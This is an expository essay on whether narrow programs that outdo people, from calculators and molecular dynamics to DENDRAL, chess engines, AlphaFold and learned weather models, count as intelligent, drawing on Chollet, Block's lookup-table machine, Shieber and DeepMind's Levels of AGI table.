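# Whether narrow computational tools that exceed human capacity count as intelligence

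## Programs that exceed people at one kind of task

A narrow tool is a computer program that does one kind of task, or a few related ones, and can't do others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. Some narrow tools do what no unaided person could, such as predicting the folded shape of a protein, forecasting the path of a storm several days ahead, or finding the best move in a difficult chess position. Since the first electronic computers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether programs like these are intelligent. They disagree partly about the programs and partly about what "intelligence" means. Some definitions require only good performance, while others require breadth, learning, understanding or goals, and a program can have one of these without the rest.

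Five programs make useful test cases, because each gets its results in a different way. They are a pocket calculator; a physics simulation; DENDRAL, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements by following rules; a chess engine; and AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins and owes its accuracy to data. Each outdoes people in at least some part of its work. The usual word for this is "superhuman", and it needs a tight meaning: better than every person at a stated task, under stated conditions. A program can be superhuman at multiplication and useless at everything else. (Opinion about such feats also drifts. People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit called the AI effect.)

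### What "beyond human capacity" can mean

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a hundred single-digit products and many additions. A careful person needs several minutes and may well make a mistake, while a calculator finishes almost instantly. Its other advantage is precision, which square roots illustrate. One old method starts from a guess x for the square root of a, replaces it with ½(x + a/x), and repeats. For the square root of 2, starting at 1.5, three rounds give a result correct to eleven decimal places. Engineers wrote every rule the calculator uses to produce the digits of its answer, including how it rounds.

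A calculator exceeds people only in speed and precision. It works on two numbers at a time, which anyone can do.

Programs can also handle more data than people can. The German weather service, the DWD, keeps a reconstruction of past global weather that fills 6.45 petabytes (Prill, 2025), or about two trillion pages at 3,000 characters a page. A weather program must also handle many quantities together, while people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. The DWD archive divides the globe into 2,949,120 points, so a single quantity such as temperature comes to 38 million values on just 13 levels of the atmosphere, and each value affects its neighbours a moment later.

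A chess position fits on 64 squares, and a chess engine exceeds people by searching deeper from it, following millions of possible continuations many moves ahead without losing track. Some computations exceed people in a way that concerns trust more than skill, because they take more steps than anyone could check. A shopkeeper who doubts a calculator can redo the sum by hand, but nobody can do that for a simulation of half a trillion steps.

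Each of the five programs carries out a finite list of simple operations, which a person with enough paper, time and patience could in principle carry out too. The programs exceed human capacity in the sense that a person could not finish the work within a lifetime or, for a storm forecast, before the storm arrives.

### A physics simulation: molecular dynamics

A simulation is a program that applies stated equations over many small steps to compute how a system changes. Chemists use one kind, molecular dynamics, to follow how proteins move and how drugs attach to them.

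The program starts from a state: the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and in the water around it. It also needs a force field, which is a formula for the energy U of any arrangement of those atoms. A typical one looks like this:

U = Σ k(b − b₀)² + Σ h(θ − θ₀)² + terms for twisted bonds + terms for atoms that share no bond

Here b is the length of a bond and b₀ its resting length, θ is the angle between two bonds and θ₀ its resting angle, and k and h set how stiff each one is. The last group of terms covers electrical attraction and repulsion, and the way atoms resist overlapping. The force on an atom points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest, F = −∇U, and Newton's second law turns the force into an acceleration, a = F/m. The program then moves every atom a very short way:

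x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t)Δt + ½a(t)Δt²

It updates the velocities in the same manner, computes all the forces again at the new positions, and repeats.

The time step, Δt, must be small because a protein's fastest motion, the stretching of its bonds, occurs at around 10¹⁴ vibrations a second. *Sampling of the conformational landscape of small proteins with Monte Carlo methods* identifies this motion as the limit on the step. One vibration lasts about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If a step covers much of a vibration, atoms overshoot and the computed energies grow uncontrollably. A step of 2 femtoseconds is common. *An elastic element in the protocadherin-15 tip link of the inner ear*, a study of a protein involved in hearing, used that step and fixed the lengths of all bonds to hydrogen, which vibrate fastest because hydrogen is the lightest atom.

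Protein folding and the binding of a drug to a protein typically take microseconds to milliseconds. Simulating one millisecond in steps of 2 femtoseconds takes 10⁻³ ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps. A person who did one step every second would need about 16,000 years. In practice it would take longer, because each step requires calculating the forces among many thousands of atoms, and *An Overview of Molecular Modeling for Drug Discovery with Specific Illustrative Examples* lists this calculation as the first reason these simulations are so computationally demanding.

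For a long time, protein motion was hard to simulate even with computers. Duan and Kollman made the first one-microsecond simulation of a protein in water in 1998. It followed a fragment of 36 amino acids and took two months of processor time, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. No continuous simulation reached a millisecond until Anton, a supercomputer that runs only molecular dynamics.

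People never see most of what such a simulation computes. The hearing study saved one snapshot every 240 picoseconds, or one step in 120,000, and the program discarded the rest after using them. Researchers therefore check a simulation by comparing its results with experiments.

People gave the protein simulation Newton's laws, the form of the energy formula, the starting arrangement, and the stiffnesses and charges. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* reports that researchers got most of the stiffnesses and charges by fitting them to quantum calculations or to experiments on small molecules that resemble pieces of protein. So even the program that looks most like written-down physics contains numbers tuned to data. The simulation produces a trajectory from these inputs alone, and nobody had that trajectory beforehand.

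### Rule-based structure analysis: DENDRAL

A structure-analysis program works out how the atoms in a molecule or material are arranged, using measurements or sequence data. Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed one of the first, DENDRAL, at Stanford University from the mid-1960s. It used measurements from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into electrically charged fragments and records their masses as a row of peaks. The chemist has to infer the structure of the whole molecule from these masses.

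For example, if an unknown substance has the formula C₄H₁₀O, the program first lists every way of joining those atoms in which carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. There are seven such structures, four alcohols and three ethers. If other evidence shows that the oxygen is bonded to a hydrogen, the program rules out the ethers. It then predicts a spectrum for each of the four alcohols from rules about where molecules break. Under one rule, an alcohol tends to break beside the carbon that holds the oxygen and to lose the larger piece, which gives main fragments of mass 31, 31, 45 and 59 for the four alcohols. If the measured spectrum has its strong peak at 45, only butan-2-ol fits.

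Any chemistry student can list the possible structures of a small molecule by hand, but the lists grow quickly with the size of the molecule. A plain hydrocarbon with ten carbon atoms can take 75 forms, and one with twenty can take 366,319. DENDRAL's generator exceeded people by producing complete lists with no duplicates. A person will miss candidates in a long list and cannot tell whether it is complete. The program as a whole was not superhuman in the strict sense. It did well on the families of compounds for which chemists had given it good rules, but it was of little use on others.

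Most of the work in building DENDRAL was turning expert chemists' knowledge of stability and fragmentation into rules that the program could apply. A later companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, derived some fragmentation rules from the spectra of known compounds. DENDRAL itself enumerated and ranked the possible structures, and so sometimes produced one that the chemists had not thought of.

### A chess engine

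A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation. The search lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on, building a tree of possible games. The evaluation gives each position a single number, which is higher when White stands better. The oldest evaluations count material (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and adjust for factors such as an exposed king. The engine computes this number for the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards. Each earlier position takes the highest value among the positions that follow it if it is White's turn, or the lowest if it is Black's. The engine then plays the move with the best value for its own side.

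An average chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching three moves deep for each side leads to 35⁶ final positions, or roughly 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them without changing the result. Suppose White has one move worth at least +1, and the search finds a Black reply that lowers the value of a second move to −2. The search can then skip Black's other replies to the second move, since White will not choose that move anyway. In the best case, when the engine happens to try the strongest moves first, pruning cuts the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000.

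IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Today an engine on an ordinary laptop beats any human player. Stockfish, the best-known engine, still searches with a procedure that people wrote, but since 2020 it has evaluated positions with a small neural network. Its developers trained the network on large numbers of positions that other searches had already scored.

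People give a game engine the rules, the search procedure, and either an evaluation function or the data and objective used to train one. The engine then computes the values of particular positions. For example, it can find that a sacrifice wins in eleven moves without anyone having supplied that result.

### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids, called residues, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the residues in human proteins. Reading a protein's sequence, by contrast, is cheap, and biologists had wanted for half a century to compute a protein's shape from its sequence.

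AlphaFold is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by hand. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented AlphaFold 2, the version used here as the test case, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. It takes in a protein's sequence and an alignment, a table that lines up that sequence with matching ones from related proteins in other species. The alignment is informative because when two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a mutation in the other, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains of the program's first version. When two columns of the table change together, this suggests that two parts of the chain lie side by side in the folded protein, even if they are far apart in the sequence.

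The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two arrays of numbers, one for the alignment and one for the pairs of residues, and passes information between them. The second part, the structure module, places the residues in space and adjusts their positions using the Evoformer's output. The program then feeds its output back in as input three times to refine the result. It produces a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and a score for each residue that estimates how reliable its placement is.

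None of this works until training has set the parameters. DeepMind repeatedly ran the network on sequences from the public archive of experimentally solved structures, measured how far each predicted structure was from the real one, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) stresses how much this depended on decades of experimental work to determine structures. People supplied the structures, the sequences, the design of the network and the measure of error, while training supplied the parameters. No biologist could have written AlphaFold's parameters or can say what most of them do individually, whereas a chemist could read DENDRAL's rules and object to one of them.

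Measuring AlphaFold 2's accuracy required structures that it could not have seen. A community experiment called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has run tests of this kind every two years since 1994. In the latest round, the organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, release only the sequences, collect the predictions, and compare them with the experimental coordinates once these arrive (CASP 2026). A standard measure is the share of residues placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, averaged over the four limits (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom). The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 finished the fourteenth round, in 2020, with a summed ranking score of 244.0, while the next team had 92.1. These scores measure distance from the rest of the field,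 so they show the size of the lead better than the size of the error. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, against 2.8 for the runner-up.

The field has since moved beyond the original program. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the sixteenth round, describes predicting the folds of single domains (compact units within a protein) as nearly solved, and reports that at least one group got the fold right for every target. Irregular stretches, truncated sequences and proteins that change shape when they meet a partner remained hard. In August 2026 Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely done the job it was built for and that outside researchers were continuing the work. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* describes tests in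 which several freely available models beat AlphaFold 3, the successor version. Tamarind sells access to such models, although the article's author began as a sceptic.

Results of the seventeenth round came out at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and protein complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel, scores the candidate structures and keeps the best. This resembles DENDRAL's generate-and-compare routine, except that learned models generate the candidates.

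### The same job by two routes: weather forecasting

The test cases differ in both task and method, so it is hard to tell what the method contributes. Weather forecasting helps because physics simulations and learned models now do the same job, and forecasters can score both against the same weather.

A physics-based weather model, like a molecular dynamics simulation, computes how a system changes in small time steps. It divides the atmosphere into cells and stores temperature, pressure, wind and humidity for each. It then applies the equations for moving air, heat and water to compute the state a few minutes later, and repeats this for up to two weeks of simulated time. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War. He spent about six weeks on a six-hour forecast for part of Europe, and the pressure change he calculated was far too large. Jacob Carley, an engineer at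 the US weather service, told WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that the service now uses tens of thousands of processors and takes about two and a half hours to run a single global forecast.

A forecast also needs a starting state. Forecasters get it by data assimilation, which blends observations from satellites, stations and aircraft with a short earlier forecast. The result, called an analysis, is the best available estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

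A learned weather model contains no equations of motion. Its developers fit the network's parameters to decades of past analyses until, given the state of the atmosphere at one time, it outputs something close to the state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds its output back in. This does not settle whether the model grasps any physics. Each step covers several hours and takes little computation. Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, reports that the US agency NOAA says its learned model needs 0.3 per cent of the computing its physics model uses for a 16-day forecast and finishes in about 40 minutes. Those figures exclude training, which uses a good deal more energy.

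*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many meteorologists treat as the gold standard, with two learned models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2. Each model produces an ensemble, a set of 50 or more forecasts that differ slightly and so give probabilities. The researchers scored forecasts of air temperature near the ground, over all the world's land, for 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the maximum for that place, month and hour in the years 1979 to 2017.

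Their main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the forecast distribution F with the observed value y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The error score is zero for a forecast that assigns all its probability to the actual outcome, and it rises as the forecast assigns probability further from that outcome. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 25 per cent better than the physics ensemble and WeatherGen 17 per cent better. For the probability of record heat, the gains were 24 and 21 per cent respectively. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than all 50 members of the physics ensemble predicted, against 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext2.

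Much of the physics model's trouble was overconfidence, since its ensemble members lay too close together. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of missed records fell to 9 to 16 per cent, level with the learned models. The corrected version still had worse overall scores. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models had a smaller lead, with gains of 7 to 19 per cent on records. Against ERA5, an older reconstruction of the weather, the ranking became unclear. The two reference datasets often differ on whether a record fell. The study covers one year and one quantity, and it does not rule out that learned models fail to extrapolate beyond their training data.

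Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion about extremes, and *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The paper compares single forecasts, instead of ensembles, from ECMWF's high-resolution physics model and three learned models for record heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. The results for heat are below.

| Model | Type | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per record observed |
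|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution run | physics | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | learned | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | learned | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | learned | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics model predicts more of the records than the learned models do, but it also gives far more false alarms. This is because a physics run simulates one possible course of the weather, including extremes. Developers usually train learned models to keep average error small, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of all possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than the worst of them. The physics model therefore does better when only record-breaking days are scored, while the learned models do better when false alarms are penalised. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, they found roughly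 the same amount of information in all four models' forecasts, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

The physics model has done better at forecasting wind. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's physics-based and learned ensembles at 9,246 stations in autumn 2025. The learned ensemble scored about 4 per cent worse at every range up to 15 days. Statistical correction closed most of the gap, and the remaining difference was significant mainly in the first few days. The gap may be partly due to grid spacing, which was 9 kilometres for the physics model and about 30 for the learned one. Rare situations are another weak point for learned models. A review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), describes a learned model that beat physics models at forecasting Eurasian cold spells three to four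 weeks ahead but did worse on an unusual circulation pattern with few precedents in its training data.

The learned models forecast temperature better than the physics-based ones and are much cheaper to run, but nobody has shown that they are better at weather in general. Forecasting centres have therefore kept both. ECMWF has run a learned ensemble beside its physics-based one since July 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures and about a thousandth of the energy use, but called the physics system indispensable for fine detail. It upgraded both systems on the same day in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA operates a learned model, a learned ensemble, and a hybrid that pools 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. The DWD added its learned model, AICON, in March 2026. Britain's Met Office has moved more slowly. Its *Exploring future forecasting*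 describes physics as still the foundation and Google's newest model as under trial. At the US National Hurricane Center, specialists weigh both kinds of model and decide which to rely on for a given storm. Google DeepMind's model has given them about one extra day of accuracy, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Learned weather models depend on physics models. For the physics model, people supplied the equations, along with approximations for clouds and other things smaller than a grid cell, and the program computes how the weather will develop. For the learned model, people supplied the network, the objective and the past analyses, and training added a mapping from one state of the atmosphere to the next. Physics models largely produced those analyses. AICON, for example, learned from 15 years of global weather analysed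 by the DWD's own physics system (DWD, 2026). Daryl Kleist of NOAA credits much of the skill of his agency's learned models to the analyses they trained on. ECMWF's learned model also starts every run from a physics-based analysis, which McNally (2026), in *Research update*, calls critical to both kinds of forecast. This dependence may lessen, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a learned system, now entering real-time trials, that forecasts directly from observations without an analysis.

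## Whether beating people at a task is enough

The simplest argument for calling a narrow tool intelligent looks only at results:

- A certain task needs intelligence when a person does it.
- The program does that task better than any person.
- Therefore the program is intelligent.

The view that beating people at a task is enough is close to a definition once used for the whole field of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats that definition as typical of a long tradition of judging programs by their skill at particular tasks. But Minsky described only what the tasks require of people, and left open whether a machine needs intelligence to do them.

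To close that gap, the argument needs the further premise that anything that does a task must have whatever a person needs to do it. This looks doubtful, because a person needs strong legs to climb to the twentieth floor, but a lift can get there without legs.

### Calculators, round trips and chess

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes care and a grasp of the method, and people who could do it in their heads used to appear on stage as prodigies. The task therefore seems to require intelligence in a person. A calculator does it better than anyone, so the argument implies that the calculator is intelligent. Most people take that conclusion as a sign that the argument is flawed.

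Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks that human minds are badly built for, because it needs a large working memory. This suggests that the argument goes wrong because a person uses care and understanding to make up for a shortage of memory, and the calculator has no such shortage.

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns, is an even plainer case. When there are few towns, people find nearly the best route by eye. Finding the longest route instead takes them some thought, and Chollet reports that they do worse at it than one of the simplest rules available, which is to go each time to the farthest town not yet visited.

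Someone could accept the conclusion and say that a calculator has a little intelligence. This position is consistent, but it means the farthest-town rule has a little intelligence too, and the word no longer captures what people wanted to know when they asked whether AlphaFold is intelligent. Someone could also argue that arithmetic never needed intelligence because it is mere rote. That argument requires a way to tell which tasks do need intelligence, other than waiting to see which ones machines can do.

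Allen Newell, a psychologist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1973 that human chess players draw on reasoning, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Many researchers of the time assumed that a program would need the same abilities to beat the world champion. Deep Blue beat him using a tree search and an evaluation function. According to Chollet, building it taught researchers little or nothing about human cognition, and neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

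Deep Blue is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a task requires the same abilities of everything that does it, unless fast, deep search is itself a form of intelligence. A defender of the argument will say that it is, and will ask why anyone thinks otherwise.

### The AI effect

The defender can point to a long record of critics changing their minds. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. The magazine Prospect gives the example of handwriting recognition, which people decided had never been AI once it became a useful product. It quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

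Defenders of the argument from performance can point to chess. Before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people accepted world-class chess as a sign of intelligence. Afterwards they stopped doing so, although all they had learned in between was how the machine played. But knowing how something works can't by itself show that it isn't intelligent. If it could, a complete neuroscience would prove that people aren't intelligent either.

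That much seems right, and it removes a common bad reason for refusing to call such tools intelligent. But the critics weren't necessarily cheating when they stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence. They had treated it as one because they believed that only broad mental abilities could produce strong chess, and Deep Blue showed that belief to be false. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a harmless allergy can cause the same rash as measles reasonably stops diagnosing measles from the rash alone.

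AlphaFold helps separate these two explanations. If people were reluctant to call a program intelligent only because they understood how it worked, they should be more willing to call AlphaFold intelligent, since nobody can interpret its millions of parameters. Many of them still hesitate, so at least some of their reluctance must have another cause.

### The process and its product

Chollet argues that playing chess well suggests intelligence in a person because people have to learn the game. We can infer that a good player acquired the skill during their lifetime, used general abilities to do so, and could use the same abilities to learn many other skills. We can't infer this about a program that reached its skill by another route. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills over a broad range.

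On this view, the AI effect is a confusion between a process and its product. The researchers who wrote a chess program used intelligence to write it, and the program is the product of that intelligence. Chollet imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ test question and writes a program that answers every question of that kind correctly. He considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematician's written proof.

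This fits the calculator, DENDRAL and the physics simulation well, since people supplied their rules or equations. It fits AlphaFold less obviously, because its parameters came from training.

Chollet answers that developers can give a system skill through data as well as through built-in knowledge. He describes a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, this program could play any video game well, although it hardly generalises. In 2019 he thought that the deep learning systems of the day resembled this program. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which had trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its public release weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. To account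 for skill that comes from data or built-in knowledge, he proposes a formal measure of how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skill.

The reply rests on two assumptions that a defender of the program can attack. One is that intelligence lies in gaining abilities and handling new problems, so using an ability one already has doesn't count. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. Chollet can answer that the test questions were unfamiliar, and he counts solving unfamiliar problems as well as acquiring skills. But the same answer supports counting the chess engine as intelligent, because after the opening, nearly every position it faces is one that nobody has seen before. To exclude the engine, Chollet has to say, and does say, that a new position in a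 known game is not new enough. The disagreement is then about how different the new problems have to be.

He also assumes that the intelligence on display belongs to the makers. But Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, and chess engines find moves that none of their programmers had in mind. The comparison with ink and paper suits the program's code, which people wrote, but not its play, much of which they didn't put there.

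I think this is the defender's best point, because the makers' intelligence clearly doesn't account for each move. But it proves less than the defender wants, since nobody had worked out most of the products that a calculator displays either. If producing results that the makers never had were enough to count as intelligence, the calculator would qualify along with the chess engine.

### A machine that looks up every answer

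In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against inferring intelligence from performance, even when a machine's behaviour is faultless. He targeted the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first removed the judge, because people are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block replaced the judge's verdict with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

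Block then described a machine that meets the definition. The number of strings of sentences that people can type in an hour is finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one, and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds those that begin with A, B, C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for an hour without a mistake, but it only searches a list, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

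If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block compares this to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. But if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, Block writes, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

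Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its answers are borrowed. He says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if the same list had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. His general view, which he calls "psychologism", is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He admits that he can't say what richer processing would have to consist of. The chess engine and AlphaFold clearly do more than Block's machine, but so does the calculator, and he doesn't say how much a program must do to qualify.

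#### Why the size of the table matters

Block estimates the length of the list by supposing that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He doesn't think this hurts his argument, because a definition of intelligence must hold in every conceivable case, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine.

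The size does matter to a more modest claim, that any machine we could actually meet that converses this well is intelligent. A machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to that claim. Size is also evidence of method. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers up to ten digits would have about 10²⁰ entries, and filling it at a billion entries a second would take some three thousand years. A pocket calculator gives the same answers from a few rules. Anyone who sees it give correct answers can tell, without opening it, that it works them out, because it is too small to hold the table.

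Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses this to defend Turing's test. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible and adds to the definition the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He then argues that conversation alone can show whether a machine meets this condition. Suppose a machine has the general capacity if it can handle at least half of all possible lines of questioning, and passes if it handles three-quarters of a random sample of k. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for a hundred trials and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of the conversations nobody tried, and to do that from memory it would need to have stored them.

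A machine can't pass the Turing test by memorizing replies for every possible conversation, because there isn't room to store them all. English carries about 5 bits of information a word, so at 200 words a minute a conversation produces roughly 17 bits a second, and each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how soon the storage runs out. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space, could cover conversations of up to 37 seconds, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross the memory. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds.

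Block had anticipated a condition of this kind, in a version he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thinks that adding it concedes that performance alone is not enough for intelligence, because a limit on storage or search is a limit on what happens inside the machine. As a point about definitions this is correct, and Shieber doesn't dispute it. Shieber has shown that performance can be very strong evidence of what happens inside the machine. He also says plainly that he has removed one objection to Turing's test and has not proved that passing it suffices for intelligence.

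Whether a narrow tool's success rules out a stored list of answers depends on how many different questions the task allows. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, and a complete table of correct moves fits in a small booklet, so an observer can't infer a player's method from perfect play. By contrast, a protein chain of 100 residues drawn from 20 amino acids can have 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, sequences. AlphaFold's results on structures that laboratories had not yet published therefore can't come from a list of every answer, though resemblance to proteins it trained on can still help a great deal. Ruling out a list is a modest achievement, however, because a calculator does it too.

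#### Simulated people and precomputed minds

Block also describes a machine that avoids the explosion in size. It starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body and computes how they all move, including the particles in the fingers as they type. This molecular dynamics simulation can run for a year with the same equipment it needs for an hour. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because it would only be computing trajectories in a way that mimics someone thinking.

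This is much less persuasive than the lookup table, since many people would say that a complete simulation of a thinking person thinks. Block concedes that he lacks the space to argue the point properly. He extends the idea to a robot that works from a description of someone's psychology. Shieber finds that case hard to distinguish from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding. Shieber adds that Block told him in 2002 that the passage goes too far.

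McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the view that a lookup table cannot be intelligent. If cognitive science one day produced a program that models a human mind, and we agreed to call it intelligent, an automatic procedure could work out its reply to every possible conversation in advance and store the results. Nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott regards the resulting table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence, except that it stops when the stored conversations end. He thinks people dismiss the table because they look only at the trivial routine that searches it. He concludes only that nobody can rule out in advance that such a table is intelligent.

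Chess has a working example of such a table. Programmers have computed the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, kings included, by starting from the final positions and working backwards. An engine with access to these tables can play the endings perfectly without searching ahead. Few people would call looking up a move intelligent. But if the engine's ordinary search is intelligent, it is odd that doing the computation beforehand should remove the intelligence. McDermott would attribute the intelligence to the computation that filled the table, while Block would look at the processing during the game. Neither could decide from the moves alone, because they are equally good either way.

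McDermott's paper also notes that the stored replies need realistic delays to pass Turing's test. If the judge asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, she should take longer over the division. A machine that answered both immediately would give itself away. A candidate passes the test by resembling a person, so it has to hide any superhuman ability, including a calculator's speed at arithmetic.

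### Calculators in the "Levels of AGI" table

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to rank AI systems by performance while leaving the question of thinking aside. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The narrow half of their table, in the version of September 2025, looks like this, with some examples left out:

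| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none stated | calculator software, compilers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU |
| 2: Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
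| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. SHRDLU, from around 1970, followed typed English commands about toy blocks. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

Two of the five test cases, a chess engine and AlphaFold, are therefore in the top row. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold there because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists do. The comparison covers only prediction, not laboratory measurement.

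The paper puts calculators at the lowest level, although they too outperform everyone at their task. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the first of the paper's six principles, which is to focus on capabilities rather than processes. Calculators and compilers would belong at Level 5 if they were judged by capability alone. Morris and colleagues justify the principle on practical grounds, arguing that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects.

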